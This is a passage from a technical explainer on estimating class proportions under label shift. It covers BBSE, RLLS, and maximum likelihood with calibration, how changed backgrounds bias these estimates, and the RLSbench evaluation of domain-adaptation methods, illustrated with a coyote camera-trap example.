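With more classes, BBSE solves the same equations in matrix form. Let C be the matrix of joint source probabilities p_s(ŷ,y), μ the vector of the shares of target predictions in each class, and w the vector of class ratios w(y) = p_t(y)/p_s(y). Then w = C⁻¹μ. If half the source pictures in the example showed coyotes, w is 0.4 for coyotes and 1.6 for everything else. The classifier can be inaccurate or biased as long as C has an inverse, which with two classes means that the true-positive and false-positive rates differ.

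The idea is much older than BBSE. Tasche traces solutions to this problem back to a 1966 paper by Gart and Buck, and Saerens and colleagues already described the confusion-matrix method as standard in 2002. Lipton and colleagues added error bounds for modern classifiers. With n source pictures, m target pictures and k classes, their bound has the form

‖ŵ − w‖² ≤ (K/σ²) (‖w‖² log n / n + k log m / m)

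where K is a constant and σ measures how well the classifier separates the classes. If it cannot tell two classes apart, σ is zero and the method fails. The bound shrinks towards zero as the samples grow, but only because it has no term for a change in P(x|y).

### Limiting the noise in small samples

Dividing by a small number magnifies sampling error. In the example, estimating from 100 target pictures gives a standard error of about 5 percentage points, even if the error rates are known exactly. A weaker classifier, with a true-positive rate of 0.6 and a false-positive rate of 0.4, gives a standard error of about 25 points.

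Azizzadenesheli and colleagues designed Regularized Learning under Label Shifts (RLLS) for this problem. They estimate how far the weights are from 1, writing θ = w − 1. Let b be the change in the share of each prediction between source and target. Then

b = Cθ   ← uses fixed P(x|y)

for the same reason as in BBSE. Since C and b are only estimates, RLLS chooses the θ that minimises

‖Ĉθ − b̂‖ + Δ‖θ‖

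where Δ is an upper limit on the likely sampling error in Ĉ. The second term penalises large shifts. The final weights are ŵ = 1 + λθ̂, with λ between 0 and 1.

In the coyote example with a balanced source, the classifier flagged 50 per cent of the source pictures and 26 per cent of the target pictures, a fall of 24 percentage points. Without the penalty, θ for coyotes is −0.6. If λ is 1, the weight is 0.4, as in BBSE. If λ is 0.5, the weight is 0.7, which corresponds to 35 per cent coyotes. Setting λ to 0 leaves the source proportions unchanged. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues' theoretical rule sets λ to 1 when there are enough target pictures for the size of shift expected, and to 0 otherwise.

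On two standard image datasets, the reported weight errors are ten times smaller than those of earlier methods when the shift and the target sample are both large. But the penalty deals with sampling noise and weakens as the source sample grows, so it offers no lasting protection if P(x|y) has changed.

Both BBSE and RLLS then retrain the classifier on the source data, counting each example w(y) times. This uses the assumption again. The correct weight for an example is

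p_t(x,y)/p_s(x,y) = [p_t(y)/p_s(y)] × [P_t(x|y)/P_s(x|y)]

and the second factor equals 1 for every picture only if P(x|y) is fixed.

### Re-weighting the classifier's probabilities

Retraining is expensive, and other researchers have found that it works less well than expected with deep networks. If the classifier gives a probability for each class, one can adjust the probabilities instead. Saerens and colleagues derive the adjustment by writing Bayes' rule once for each site:

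P_s(x|y) = P_s(y|x) p_s(x) / p_s(y)

P_t(x|y) = P_t(y|x) p_t(x) / p_t(y)

They then set the two left-hand sides equal, which is where they use fixed P(x|y). Since the probabilities for each picture must add up to 1, the result is

P_t(y|x) = w(y) P_s(y|x) / Σ_j w(j) P_s(j|x)

The correction multiplies each class probability by the ratio of the class's new proportion to its old one, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For example, if coyotes go from 5 to 30 per cent of the pictures, the ratios are 6 for coyotes and about 0.74 for everything else. If the classifier gives a blurred picture a 40 per cent probability of showing a coyote, the adjusted probability is 84 per cent.

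### Maximum likelihood

The formula requires the target proportions, which are usually unknown. Saerens and colleagues estimate them by asking which proportions make the observed target pictures most likely. For m pictures, the likelihood is

L = Π_k Σ_y P_t(x_k|y) p_t(y)

L = Π_k Σ_y P_s(x_k|y) p_t(y)   ← uses fixed P(x|y)

Bayes' rule then replaces P_s(x_k|y) with P_s(y|x_k) p_s(x_k) / p_s(y). The factor p_s(x_k) does not depend on the proportions, so it makes no difference to which ones are best. What remains is to maximise

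Σ_k log Σ_y p_t(y) P_s(y|x_k) / p_s(y)

which requires only the classifier's probabilities and the source proportions.

Saerens and colleagues do this by expectation-maximisation (EM). They take the source proportions as a first estimate and use it to re-weight the probabilities for every target picture. They then average the re-weighted probabilities over all the pictures to get a new estimate, and repeat both steps with it until the estimate stops changing.

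In the coyote example, the source is balanced, and 90 per cent of the pictures that the classifier flags show coyotes, as do 10 per cent of the rest. Suppose that the classifier gives each flagged picture a coyote probability of 0.9 and every other picture 0.1. At the new camera, it flags 26 per cent of the pictures, so the first average is 0.26 × 0.9 + 0.74 × 0.1 = 0.308. Re-weighting the probabilities with this estimate and averaging again gives 0.243, then 0.219, and the estimates approach 0.2, the same answer as before. With an estimate of 0.2, a flagged picture has a 69 per cent probability of showing a coyote, down from 90 per cent.

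In an early test on artificial data, Saerens and colleagues trained a small network on balanced classes and applied it to data in which one class made up 10 per cent of the examples. The EM estimate of that share was 14.7 per cent, and the confusion-matrix estimate was 18.1 per cent. Re-weighting with the EM estimate raised accuracy from 90.1 to 93.6 per cent, close to the 94.0 per cent obtained with the true proportions.

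### Why calibration matters

Maximum likelihood relies on the classifier being calibrated at the source, which means, for example, that 80 per cent of the pictures to which it gives a coyote probability of 0.8 do show coyotes. Neural networks are often overconfident. If the classifier in the example gave 0.99 and 0.01 to the same two groups of pictures, maximum likelihood would estimate 25.5 per cent coyotes instead of 20. This would not affect BBSE, because it measures the error rates directly.

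Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, therefore calibrate the classifier before running EM. A network produces a score z_i for each class i, which it normally converts to a probability proportional to exp(z_i). Their bias-corrected temperature scaling uses

exp(z_i/T + b_i)

instead, where b_i here is a constant for each class, not a background. They fit T and the constants on held-out source pictures. T corrects general overconfidence, and the constants correct a tendency to favour some classes. They also take the source proportions from the average of the calibrated probabilities, not from a count of the labels. With enough data, this guarantees that EM leaves the proportions alone when nothing has changed. Finally, they prove that the likelihood is concave, so EM cannot get stuck at a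 local maximum, which Saerens and colleagues had thought possible.

Later work uses the name Maximum Likelihood Label Shift (MLLS) for calibration followed by maximum likelihood. Alexandari and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, under a severe shift with 8,000 target pictures. The mean squared error of the weights was 0.0080 for EM without calibration, 0.0009 for a version of BBSE that uses probabilities, and 0.0002 for EM with the bias-corrected calibration. When they changed the proportion of healthy eyes in a set of retinal photographs from 73 to 50 per cent, EM improved accuracy by about 2 percentage points without calibration and by between 4 and 5 with it. For mild shifts among the hundred classes of CIFAR-100, however, RLLS had a lower error than MLLS when there were 10,000 pictures.

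Alexandari and colleagues and Garg and colleagues created label shifts in their experiments by drawing different proportions of each class from a single dataset, so P(x|y) stayed fixed. Their results show which method makes the best use of the data when the assumption holds, but they don't measure how well the methods work at new hospitals or with new cameras.

### How BBSE and MLLS are related

Garg and colleagues show that both methods do the same thing with different amounts of information. Each reduces a picture to a summary z, then looks for weights that make the re-weighted source summaries match the target ones:

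p_t(z) = Σ_y p_s(z,y) w(y)   ← uses fixed P(x|y)

In BBSE, z is the predicted class, and solving the equations directly gives the weights. MLLS instead uses the full set of calibrated probabilities as z and estimates the weights by maximum likelihood. A picture with a coyote probability of 0.51 therefore counts the same as one with 0.99 in BBSE, but not in MLLS.

Garg and colleagues tested whether MLLS's advantage came from maximum likelihood or from the extra information in the full probabilities by running maximum likelihood on the predicted classes alone. It did about as well as BBSE. With the full probabilities, its mean squared error was 2 to 10 times lower, depending on the size of the shift, so the advantage comes from the extra information. They also show that, for a calibrated classifier, both methods need the confusion matrix built from its probabilities to be invertible in order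 to identify the proportions.

One analysis of MLLS splits its error into two parts. The first comes from having a limited number of target pictures, m, and shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. The second comes from poor calibration, and more target pictures do not reduce it. Calibration here is measured on source data, since checking it at the target would require labels.

### How much has to stay fixed

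Strictly, neither estimator needs all of P(x|y) to stay the same. BBSE needs only the confusion matrix to stay the same. If the vegetation behind the coyotes changes but the classifier's error rates do not, BBSE still estimates the proportions correctly. Re-weighting individual pictures also requires each picture to provide the same evidence as before.

Tasche weakens the assumption differently, requiring what he calls an invariant density ratio. This is the common-factor condition from the earlier discussion of new equipment, applied to two classes whose proportions may also change. Suppose 20 per cent of the pictures in each class are too blurred to identify at the source and 40 per cent at the target, while the clear pictures look the same at both sites. Blurred pictures favour neither class at either site, so re-weighting is still correct. Maximum likelihood also still works if the classifier's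 probabilities are exact, because the common factor cancels when proportions are compared. BBSE may not work, because more blurred pictures can change the classifier's error rates.

A spurious correlation between class and background violates the assumption of an invariant density ratio, because the background becomes more common in one class than in the other. How much this biases the estimates depends on how much the classifier relies on the background.

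### Recent variants

Most recent work extends these methods to new tasks and keeps P(x|y) fixed. *Efficient Inference under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) estimates target quantities other than the class proportions, with as little statistical error as possible. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) and *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) propose new ways to estimate the proportions. *Conformal Bayes under Label Shift* (2026) applies label shift to conformal prediction, which gives a set of plausible answers instead of a single one, and lists fixed P(x|y) as its first assumption.

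Lecestre (2026), in *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*, allows small departures from the assumption that P(x|y) stays fixed. In his model, a small share of the target data can come from any distribution, and the rest follows label shift. He proves that the resulting error in the maximum-likelihood estimate depends on the size of that share and not on what the stray data look like. This guarantee helps when a few images are corrupted or an unknown species occasionally appears, but it is of little use when a new scanner alters every image at the site.

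Other recent methods, such as the one Cheng and colleagues propose for group-label shift, give up fixed P(x|y) altogether.

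## How does a change of background bias these methods?

BBSE and MLLS return an estimate whether or not P(x|y) is the same at both sites. When it isn't, the effect of the new backgrounds appears in both methods' estimates as a change in class proportions. For BBSE, the size of this error can be calculated exactly from the classifier's error rates at the two sites.

### The error in BBSE

Let M_s be the matrix of source rates P_s(ŷ|y), with one column for each class, and let M_t be the same matrix at the target. If π is the vector of true target proportions, the classifier's predictions on the target pictures have the shares M_tπ. BBSE has no way to see M_t, so it solves its equations with M_s and returns

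π̂ = M_s⁻¹ M_t π

Since π equals M_s⁻¹M_sπ, the error is

π̂ − π = M_s⁻¹ (M_t − M_s) π

The middle factor is the change in the classifier's error rates. Multiplying it by π weights each class by how common it is at the target, so a class absent there adds nothing to the error, however different it would have looked. The product is the change in the prediction shares caused by appearance alone. M_s⁻¹ then converts this change into class proportions, as if more or fewer coyotes had caused it. The formula contains no sample size, so collecting more pictures doesn't reduce the error.

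With two classes, write TPR for the true-positive rate and FPR for the false-positive rate. If π is now the proportion of coyotes, the error becomes

π̂ − π = [π(TPR_t − TPR_s) + (1 − π)(FPR_t − FPR_s)] / (TPR_s − FPR_s)

The two terms in the numerator can cancel. If the new background lowers the true-positive rate by 10 percentage points and raises the false-positive rate by 10, the estimate is right only when half the pictures show coyotes.

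A weak classifier enlarges the error because the denominator, the difference between the two source rates, is small. Suppose the new background raises the share of flagged pictures by 5 percentage points. With source rates of 0.9 and 0.1, the estimate is off by 5/0.8, or about 6 points. With rates of 0.6 and 0.4, it is off by 5/0.2, or 25 points. Sampling noise grows by the same factor, but a larger sample reduces that noise without reducing the bias.

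With more classes, the smallest singular value of M_s, σ_min, replaces the denominator. It is the smallest factor by which M_s can stretch a vector, and it is close to zero when the classifier can barely distinguish some of the classes. The length of the error is at most ‖(M_t − M_s)π‖ / σ_min.

How close the error comes to this limit depends on which classes the background affects. Suppose that a classifier always recognises deer but labels 45 per cent of foxes as coyotes and 45 per cent of coyotes as foxes. If a new background changes the label of 3 per cent of all pictures from "coyote" to "fox", BBSE overestimates foxes by 30 percentage points and underestimates coyotes by the same amount. If it instead changes 3 per cent from "deer" to the other two labels in equal parts, BBSE underestimates deer by 3 points and overestimates the others by 1.5 each. The first pattern is probably more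 common, since a misleading background is most likely to change the label when two animals look alike.

### Where the change in error rates comes from

If pictures of a given class on a given background look the same at both sites, then the change in each entry of the matrix is

P_t(ŷ|y) − P_s(ŷ|y) = Σ_b P(ŷ|y,b) [p_t(b|y) − p_s(b|y)]

The terms in brackets add up to zero, so the whole sum is zero if the classifier is equally accurate on every background. It is also zero if each background is as common within each class as before. BBSE is therefore biased only when the mix of backgrounds within a class changes and the classifier's error rates depend on the background.

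For example, a classifier might flag 95 per cent of coyotes on grass but only 45 per cent of coyotes on scrub. It might also wrongly flag 12 per cent of other animals on grass and 2 per cent on scrub. At the source, 90 per cent of the coyotes and 80 per cent of the other animals are photographed on grass, which gives a true-positive rate of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.1. The new site is drier, and only 30 per cent of each group are photographed on grass, so the true-positive rate falls to 0.6 and the false-positive rate to 0.05.

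### When the correction makes things worse

Suppose that half the animals at the drier site are coyotes. The classifier flags 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 32.5 per cent of the pictures. BBSE "corrects" this figure to

(0.325 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.281

The true value is 50 per cent, so the plain count was closer.

The error of a plain count has two parts. One comes from mistakes the classifier would make even if P(x|y) were fixed, and the other comes from the new background. BBSE removes the first part and divides the second by TPR_s − FPR_s, which is 0.8 here. In this example the first part is zero, because false positives and missed coyotes would balance exactly under the source rates, so BBSE only makes the error 25% larger. Tasche found in *Does quantification without adjustments work?* (2016) that even under label shift, plain counting can work if the classifier flags the right number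 of examples at the source and the target proportions stay close to the source ones.

The problem also arises at proportions other than one half. With these rates, BBSE returns 0.69π − 0.06, and it does worse than the plain count whenever coyotes make up less than about 82 per cent of the animals. If they make up 5 per cent, it returns −3 per cent. BBSE estimates changes over time somewhat better. If coyotes at the drier site go from 20 to 40 per cent, the estimate rises from 7.5 to 21 per cent, only about two thirds of the true increase.

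### A classifier that follows the background

A smaller example, with only two cues in each picture, allows an exact comparison of BBSE and MLLS. The content cue is the animal's shape, which indicates the right class 80 per cent of the time at both sites. The background cue is the ground, which is either grass or scrub. At the source, grass is behind 90 per cent of coyotes and scrub is behind 90 per cent of other animals, so the ground indicates the right class 90 per cent of the time. At the target, grass is behind half the animals in each class and scrub is behind the other half. The cues are independent within each class, and half the source pictures show coyotes.

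The four possible pictures are listed below, for a target where 10 per cent of the animals are coyotes:

| Shape suggests | Ground | Probability of a coyote at the source | Share of target pictures | True probability at the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| coyote | grass | 0.973 | 0.13 | 0.308 |
| other animal | grass | 0.692 | 0.37 | 0.027 |
| coyote | scrub | 0.308 | 0.13 | 0.308 |
| other animal | scrub | 0.027 | 0.37 | 0.027 |

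(The probabilities on scrub agree only by coincidence. Scrub lowers the odds of a coyote at the source by a factor of nine, and so does the fall from 50 to 10 per cent coyotes at the target.)

At the source, the ground is a more reliable cue than the animal's shape, so the most accurate source classifier ignores shape and labels every picture with grass "coyote". It is right 90 per cent of the time, with a true-positive rate of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.1. At the target both rates are 0.5, so the classifier labels half the pictures "coyote" whatever the true proportion. BBSE then returns (0.5 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.5, an estimate of 50 per cent coyotes even if there are none.

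The bias is worse if grass is behind 30 per cent of the coyotes at the target and 70 per cent of the other animals. BBSE then returns 0.75 − 0.5π, so it estimates 70 per cent coyotes at a site with 10 per cent, and 30 per cent at a site with 90 per cent.

In MLLS, the animal's shape still has some influence through the probabilities. With two classes, maximum likelihood needs only the ratio R(x) = P_s(x|1)/P_s(x|0), which is the strength of the evidence that a picture gives for class 1. Tasche writes the estimate q as the solution of

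average over target pictures of (R(x) − 1) / (1 + q(R(x) − 1)) = 0

The values of R, in the order of the table, are 36, 2.25, 0.44 and 0.028. At q = 0.365 the four kinds of picture contribute 0.330, 0.318, −0.091 and −0.558, which sum to zero up to rounding. MLLS therefore estimates 36.5 per cent coyotes when the true share is 10 per cent. It would estimate 33 per cent if the target had no coyotes and 67 per cent if it had only coyotes.

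The calculation uses the exact source probabilities and assumes an unlimited number of pictures, so the error does not come from poor calibration or a shortage of data. With unlimited data, maximum likelihood picks the mixture of source classes closest to the target distribution in Kullback-Leibler divergence. Half the target pictures show grass, which at the source would be strong evidence for many coyotes. The animals' shapes are evidence for far fewer, and the estimate ends up between the two.

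A less accurate classifier that uses only the animal's shape avoids this bias. Its true and false positive rates are 0.8 and 0.2 at both sites, so it flags 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26 per cent of the target pictures, and BBSE returns the correct proportion, (0.26 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.1. When P(x|y) is fixed, better predictors give estimates with less sampling error, as Lipton and colleagues point out. Here, however, P(x|y) changes, and the classifier with 90 per cent accuracy at the source gives a useless estimate while the one with 80 per cent gives the right one. Using the background can raise accuracy at the source, so source accuracy is a poor guide to which classifier to use for estimating proportions elsewhere.

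### Correct proportions do not repair the probabilities

Suppose the wildlife agency learns that 10 per cent of the animals at the new site are coyotes. Re-weighting with this figure divides the odds of a coyote by nine. For a coyote-like shape on grass, the odds fall from 36:1 to 4:1, a probability of 80 per cent. The true probability is 31 per cent, because grass is no longer evidence for or against a coyote.

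With the MLLS estimate of 36.5 per cent, the re-weighted probability is 95 per cent, and the classifier still classifies every picture by the ground and is right half the time. Re-weighting with the true proportions raises its accuracy to 85 per cent, because it then labels an animal a coyote only when both cues agree. But a classifier that never used the coyote label would do better, because 90 per cent of the animals are not coyotes.

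### Narrow intervals around the wrong value

An analyst who took 1,000 pictures at the new site and used the background-following classifier would report about 50 per cent coyotes, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 46 to 54. With the shape-only classifier, the interval would be slightly wider and centred near the true percentage. The interval covers only sampling error, so the analyst can't tell from its width that P(x|y) has changed.

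*From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026), which constructs confidence regions for the class weights, includes a small experiment on this with two-dimensional simulated data. To break the label-shift assumption, the experiment sets the target's covariance to 1.2 times the identity matrix. It then uses the class weights in conformal prediction, which should produce sets of classes that contain the true class 90 per cent of the time.

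With small and moderate samples, coverage for the two versions that use the confidence regions stayed above 90 per cent, because the regions were wide enough to absorb the bias as well as the noise. As the samples grew, the regions shrank and coverage fell towards that of the method without them. The paper warns that the good results at small sizes were observed in this one design and are not guaranteed. Still, the same pattern should apply more widely, since any interval that covers only sampling error must eventually become narrower than a fixed bias as the sample grows.

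### When a new background does no harm

Suppose that the background tells nothing about the class at either site, so p(b|1) = p(b|0) at the source and again at the target. The backgrounds themselves may be quite different. If content and background are independent within each class, then

P(x|1) / P(x|0) = [p(c|1) p(b)] / [p(c|0) p(b)] = p(c|1) / p(c|0)

The background cancels, and the ratio is the same at both sites even though P(x|y) has changed. This is a case of Tasche's invariant density ratio, which requires that for every picture

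P_s(x|1) / P_s(x|0) = P_t(x|1) / P_t(x|0)

The proof that maximum likelihood remains correct under this condition, given exact source probabilities, is short. If R is also the right ratio at the target and q is the true proportion, then p_t(x) = P_t(x|0)[1 + q(R(x) − 1)]. Putting this into the equation for the estimate turns the average into

∫ [P_t(x|1) − P_t(x|0)] dx = 1 − 1 = 0

The true proportion is therefore a solution, and Tasche shows that there is only one.

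The ratio holds if each background favours the same class by the same factor at both sites, even if the background carries information about the class. With only two backgrounds, their frequencies within each class cannot change between sites unless neither carries information, because the two factors otherwise determine those frequencies. With three or more, the frequencies can change to some extent. Suppose forest is twice as common behind coyotes as behind other animals, scrub is equally common and grass is half as common. Forest, scrub and grass could then be behind 40, 40 and 20 per cent of the coyotes at one site, and 20, 70 and 10 per cent at another.

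BBSE can be wrong even when the ratio of the class densities is the same at both sites, because the classifier's error rates may still change. Tasche gives an example with a single numerical feature. At the source, the two classes follow normal distributions with means 0 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1. At the target, the class densities have different shapes but the same ratio. With unlimited data, maximum likelihood recovers every proportion exactly, while the confusion-matrix method estimates 29.1 per cent when the true proportion is 30 per cent, and 87.6 per cent when it is 90 per cent.

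Tasche then changes the ratio itself, to its square root. A value that favours one class by 4 to 1 at the source now favours it by only 2 to 1. Both methods are then wrong, again with unlimited data:

| True proportion (%) | Confusion matrix (%) | Maximum likelihood (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.8 | 13.1 |
| 10 | 21.9 | 20.2 |
| 50 | 49.0 | 49.5 |
| 90 | 76.2 | 78.8 |
| 99 | 82.3 | 85.8 |

As in the two-cue example, the estimates move towards the middle, because weaker evidence at the target looks like a more even mixture of the classes. Maximum likelihood does slightly better throughout, but the difference between the methods is small compared with the error they share.

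A third method in the same experiment shows that an unsound method can still give a nearly correct estimate. It repeatedly adjusts the classifier's threshold and counts the positive answers. Tasche proves that it can be wrong even under label shift, where it gave 1.2 per cent when the true figure was 10 per cent. With the weakened evidence it gave 9.1 per cent, much closer than either of the sound methods, because its own bias happened to offset the bias from the shift.

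*Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) studies a shift in which the density ratio changes by a constant factor, the same for every picture, and suggests the name "scaled density ratios". A change in class proportions also multiplies the odds of every picture by a constant, and unlabelled pictures are not enough to separate the two constants. The paper shows that the shift is not fully identifiable without target labels or further assumptions. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) therefore finds the shift unsuitable for estimating class proportions without added constraints, but considers covariate shift and sparse joint shift usable.

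### Why an unseen background can still cause errors

The argument that an uninformative background does no harm applies to the true density ratio. A network has to learn that ratio from the source data, so it can't learn how to treat a background that never occurs there. If no source picture contains snow, two networks can agree on every source picture, and so have the same training loss, yet give opposite answers on pictures with snow. Calibration can't show which network is right, because it also uses source pictures.

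Suppose that 40 per cent of the pictures at a new site show snow, equally often behind every kind of animal, and that the source has no snow. A classifier that judged only the animal would be unaffected. But suppose a network flags 90 per cent of coyotes and 10 per cent of other animals on familiar backgrounds, and 50 per cent of coyotes and 40 per cent of other animals on snow. Its overall rates at the new site are 74 and 22 per cent. If 20 per cent of the animals there are coyotes, the network flags 32.4 per cent of the pictures, and BBSE, using the network's rates from the source, estimates that 28 per cent are coyotes.

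Even when trained on balanced data, the Prov-GigaPath classifier that Grisi and colleagues tested did about as badly on unseen data as this network does on snow. A network can avoid such errors only if it responds to an unfamiliar background as it would to a familiar one, and neither BBSE nor MLLS checks for this.

### What the robustness bounds promise

Some theorems do limit the damage when the departure from label shift is small. Lecestre measures the departure by the Hellinger distance, h, between two distributions P and Q with densities p and q:

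h²(P,Q) = ½ ∫ (√p(x) − √q(x))² dx

It is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if they have no overlap. The Kullback-Leibler divergence would be less convenient because it becomes infinite if the target has even a few pictures of a kind that has zero probability under the source distributions.

For m target pictures and k classes, and with the source distribution of each class known exactly, his bound on the maximum-likelihood estimate has the form

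C ‖π̂ − π‖₁² ≤ h²(p_t, Σ_y π_y P_s(x|y)) + (k log(m/k) + ξ)/m

The bound holds with probability at least 1 − e^(−ξ). Its left-hand side contains the square of the summed absolute errors in the proportions. The constant C becomes small when the classes overlap, so hard-to-separate classes loosen the bound, just as they magnify the error of BBSE. The last term is sampling error, which goes to zero as m grows. The first term on the right is the squared distance between the target pictures and what label shift would predict for the true proportions, and it does not go to zero as m grows.

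If stray pictures make up a share λ of the target data and the rest follow label shift, this distance is at most λ. Individual outliers count in the same way, by their share of the sample. Lecestre concludes that contamination makes little difference if λ is small compared with k log(m/k)/m, which is about 1.2 per cent for two classes and 1,000 pictures and falls as the number of pictures grows. Since the bound is on the squared error, 1 per cent contamination can permit an error of the order of 10 percentage points, even before the constant is included. The guarantee also applies only to the class proportions among the pictures that are not stray. If a faulty camera photographs mostly coyotes, these proportions differ from those of all the animals at the site.

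In practice we have a classifier's probabilities rather than the exact distributions. Lecestre's version for this case adds the classifier's average error at the source, multiplied by the largest ratio of target to source proportions.

The bound is uninformative unless the change of background is very small. In the two-cue example with 10 per cent coyotes, the squared distance is 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the proof multiplies it by about 300. With that constant, the bound excludes no possible estimate unless the squared distance is below about 1/600, even with perfectly separated classes and unlimited pictures. The constants come from the method of proof and are probably far larger than necessary, but with them the theorem gives no guarantee for MLLS at a new camera or hospital where the background of most images has changed.

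A good fit to the target data does not guarantee correct proportions either. Lecestre's general theorem applies to any set of proportions, including wrong ones. If the target pictures match a mixture of source classes with the wrong proportions, the distance for those proportions is zero and the estimate converges to them. This happens in the two-cue example if only the ground in each picture is kept, because half the target pictures show grass, as they would in a source with 50 per cent coyotes.

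Azizzadenesheli and colleagues have a corresponding result for the classifier that RLLS retrains. They measure the departure from label shift by

d_e = E_t |1 − P_s(x|y)/P_t(x|y)|

where the average is over the target data. Their bound on the classifier's extra error at the target increases by 2(1 + λ)d_e, where λ is now the RLLS setting between 0 and 1 that controls how much of the estimated correction to apply. Applying it in full thus doubles this term. They expect the method to perform reasonably when the departure is slight. If grass goes from 90 to 87.5 per cent of the coyote pictures, and its share changes by as much for the other animals, d_e is 0.05 and the bound permits 20 percentage points of additional error. In the two-cue example, d_e is 0.8 and the term is 3.2, although the error cannot exceed 1.

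*Robust Multi-Source Domain Adaptation under Label Shift* (Xu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) offers a different kind of protection when there are several source sites. It assumes that most of them share P(x|y) with the target and that an unknown minority do not. For each source site, the method measures how well a mixture of that site's classes reproduces the target pictures. It starts from a rough estimate of the class proportions and measures how much the fit at each site changes as it adjusts that estimate. The fit changes in similar ways at sites that satisfy label shift, which makes the other sites easier to identify and leave out.

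According to their analysis, the effect of the bad sites on the error is roughly proportional to √(ε/n), where ε is the share of such sites and n is the number of examples from each site. This effect shrinks as n grows, unlike the bias in BBSE. The method would help an agency with forty cameras of which eight have unusual backgrounds. But if the new camera is the one with the unusual background, none of the forty satisfies the assumption, and leaving some of them out does not help.

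## How accurate are adapted classifiers when P(x|y) and class proportions both change?

BBSE and MLLS use unlabelled pictures from a new site only to estimate its class proportions. Adaptation methods use them to change the network itself, so that it works better with the site's backgrounds or equipment. The two aims can conflict. If coyotes are rarer at the new site, a method that makes that site's pictures as a whole resemble the source pictures may remove part of the difference by making other animals look like coyotes.

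Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) tested in *RLSbench* how accurate adapted classifiers are when appearance and class proportions change together. They compared 13 adaptation methods and trained more than 30,000 models.

### How RLSbench varies the target

The benchmark uses 14 datasets: eleven of images, two of tabular records and one of online comments. The team formed 56 source-target pairs from these datasets, with little or no difference in class proportions between source and target. They then resampled the targets to change the proportions, which gave 560 pairs.

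They drew the new proportions from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random sets of proportions that add up to 1. If a class originally makes up a share m of the target, its parameter is αm. Its average share over many draws is still m, with a standard deviation of

√(m(1 − m)/(α + 1))

The team set α to 10, 3, 1 or 0.5, or left the class proportions unchanged. For a class that starts at 50 per cent, the standard deviation of its share of the target is 15 percentage points at α = 10 and 41 points at α = 0.5. With two equally common classes and α = 0.5, one class makes up more than 90 per cent of the target in about 62 per cent of draws.

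The team writes the limit on P(x|y) in relaxed label shift as

max_y D(P_s(x|y), P_t(x|y)) < ε

where D is some measure of distance between distributions. They point out that nobody has rigorously characterised how such changes arise in practice, so they use existing pairs of datasets and do not set D or ε. In some pairs, source and target come from the same distribution. Once the proportions change, these are cases of pure label shift and serve as a comparison.

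The team selected models by their accuracy on held-out source data and kept each method's settings the same across datasets. Some earlier studies had used target labels to select models, which a hospital with no labelled images of its own can't do.

### The adaptation methods

Every method competes with a source-only classifier. The team trained several versions of it, some with augmentation, meaning random alterations to the training pictures. The adaptation methods belong to three families:

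| Family | Methods | Use of the target pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Domain alignment | DANN, CDANN, IW-DANN, IW-CDANN | Train the features so that a second network cannot tell source from target; the IW versions also weight source examples by estimated class ratios |
| Self-training | Pseudolabelling, FixMatch, NoisyStudent, SENTRY | Train on the network's own predictions for target pictures |
| Test-time adaptation | BN-adapt, TENT, CORAL | Adjust a trained network to the target's feature statistics or make its predictions more confident |

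The self-training methods differ mainly in which predictions they rely on. FixMatch takes confident predictions on lightly altered pictures and trains the network to make the same predictions on heavily altered versions. NoisyStudent trains a new network on the old one's predictions while adding noise. SENTRY raises the network's confidence in a prediction if it stays the same over several altered versions of the picture, and lowers it otherwise.

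BN-adapt works on batch normalisation, a step inside many networks that subtracts a feature's mean and divides by its standard deviation. A trained network normally uses values from the source, and BN-adapt replaces them with values from the target. TENT does the same and then adjusts the scale and offset that follow each normalisation, in order to reduce the entropy of the predictions,

−Σ_y P(y|x) log P(y|x)

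which is lowest when one class has all the probability.

### Why adaptation can lower accuracy

When class proportions changed severely, most adaptation methods did worse than the source-only classifier. Researchers already knew that domain-adversarial methods such as DANN had this problem, and *RLSbench* found it in the other families of methods too.

A small calculation explains the failure of BN-adapt. Suppose a network reduces each picture to one number, normally distributed within each class with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is 1 for coyotes and −1 for other animals. Half the source pictures show coyotes, so the overall mean is 0, and the classifier labels anything above 0 a coyote. Its error rate is 16 per cent.

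A new camera may have a brighter flash that adds 1.5 to every value, or a smaller share of coyotes, or both. BN-adapt subtracts the target's mean in each case. (It also rescales the values, but that makes no difference to a threshold at zero.) The error rates are:

| Target | Source-only classifier (%) | After BN-adapt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Same flash, 10% coyotes | 16 | 38 |
| Brighter flash, 50% coyotes | 35 | 16 |
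| Brighter flash, 10% coyotes | 62 | 38 |

In the first row, the mean of the target pictures is −0.8 only because coyotes are rare. BN-adapt removes this difference as if the camera had caused it, which moves the average for other animals to −0.2, close to the threshold. The classifier then mistakes 42 per cent of the other animals for coyotes. In the second row, the flash causes the whole difference and the correction works perfectly. In the last row, BN-adapt helps, but the error rate is still more than twice the error rate at the source.

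Another weakness of TENT is that a network can lower the entropy of its predictions by assigning more and more pictures to one class, because entropy doesn't depend on whether the predictions are correct.

Self-training depends on the quality of the network's predictions at the new site. In the two-cue example, the cues are shape and ground, and 10 per cent of the animals at the target are coyotes. A method that accepts only predictions with a probability of at least 95 per cent would label coyote-like shapes on grass as coyotes, and 69 per cent of those labels would be wrong. It would also label other shapes on scrub as other animals, nearly always correctly. It would leave out the pictures where shape and ground disagree. These make up half the target, and the network could have learned from them that the ground no longer indicates the animal.

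### Balancing first, then re-weighting

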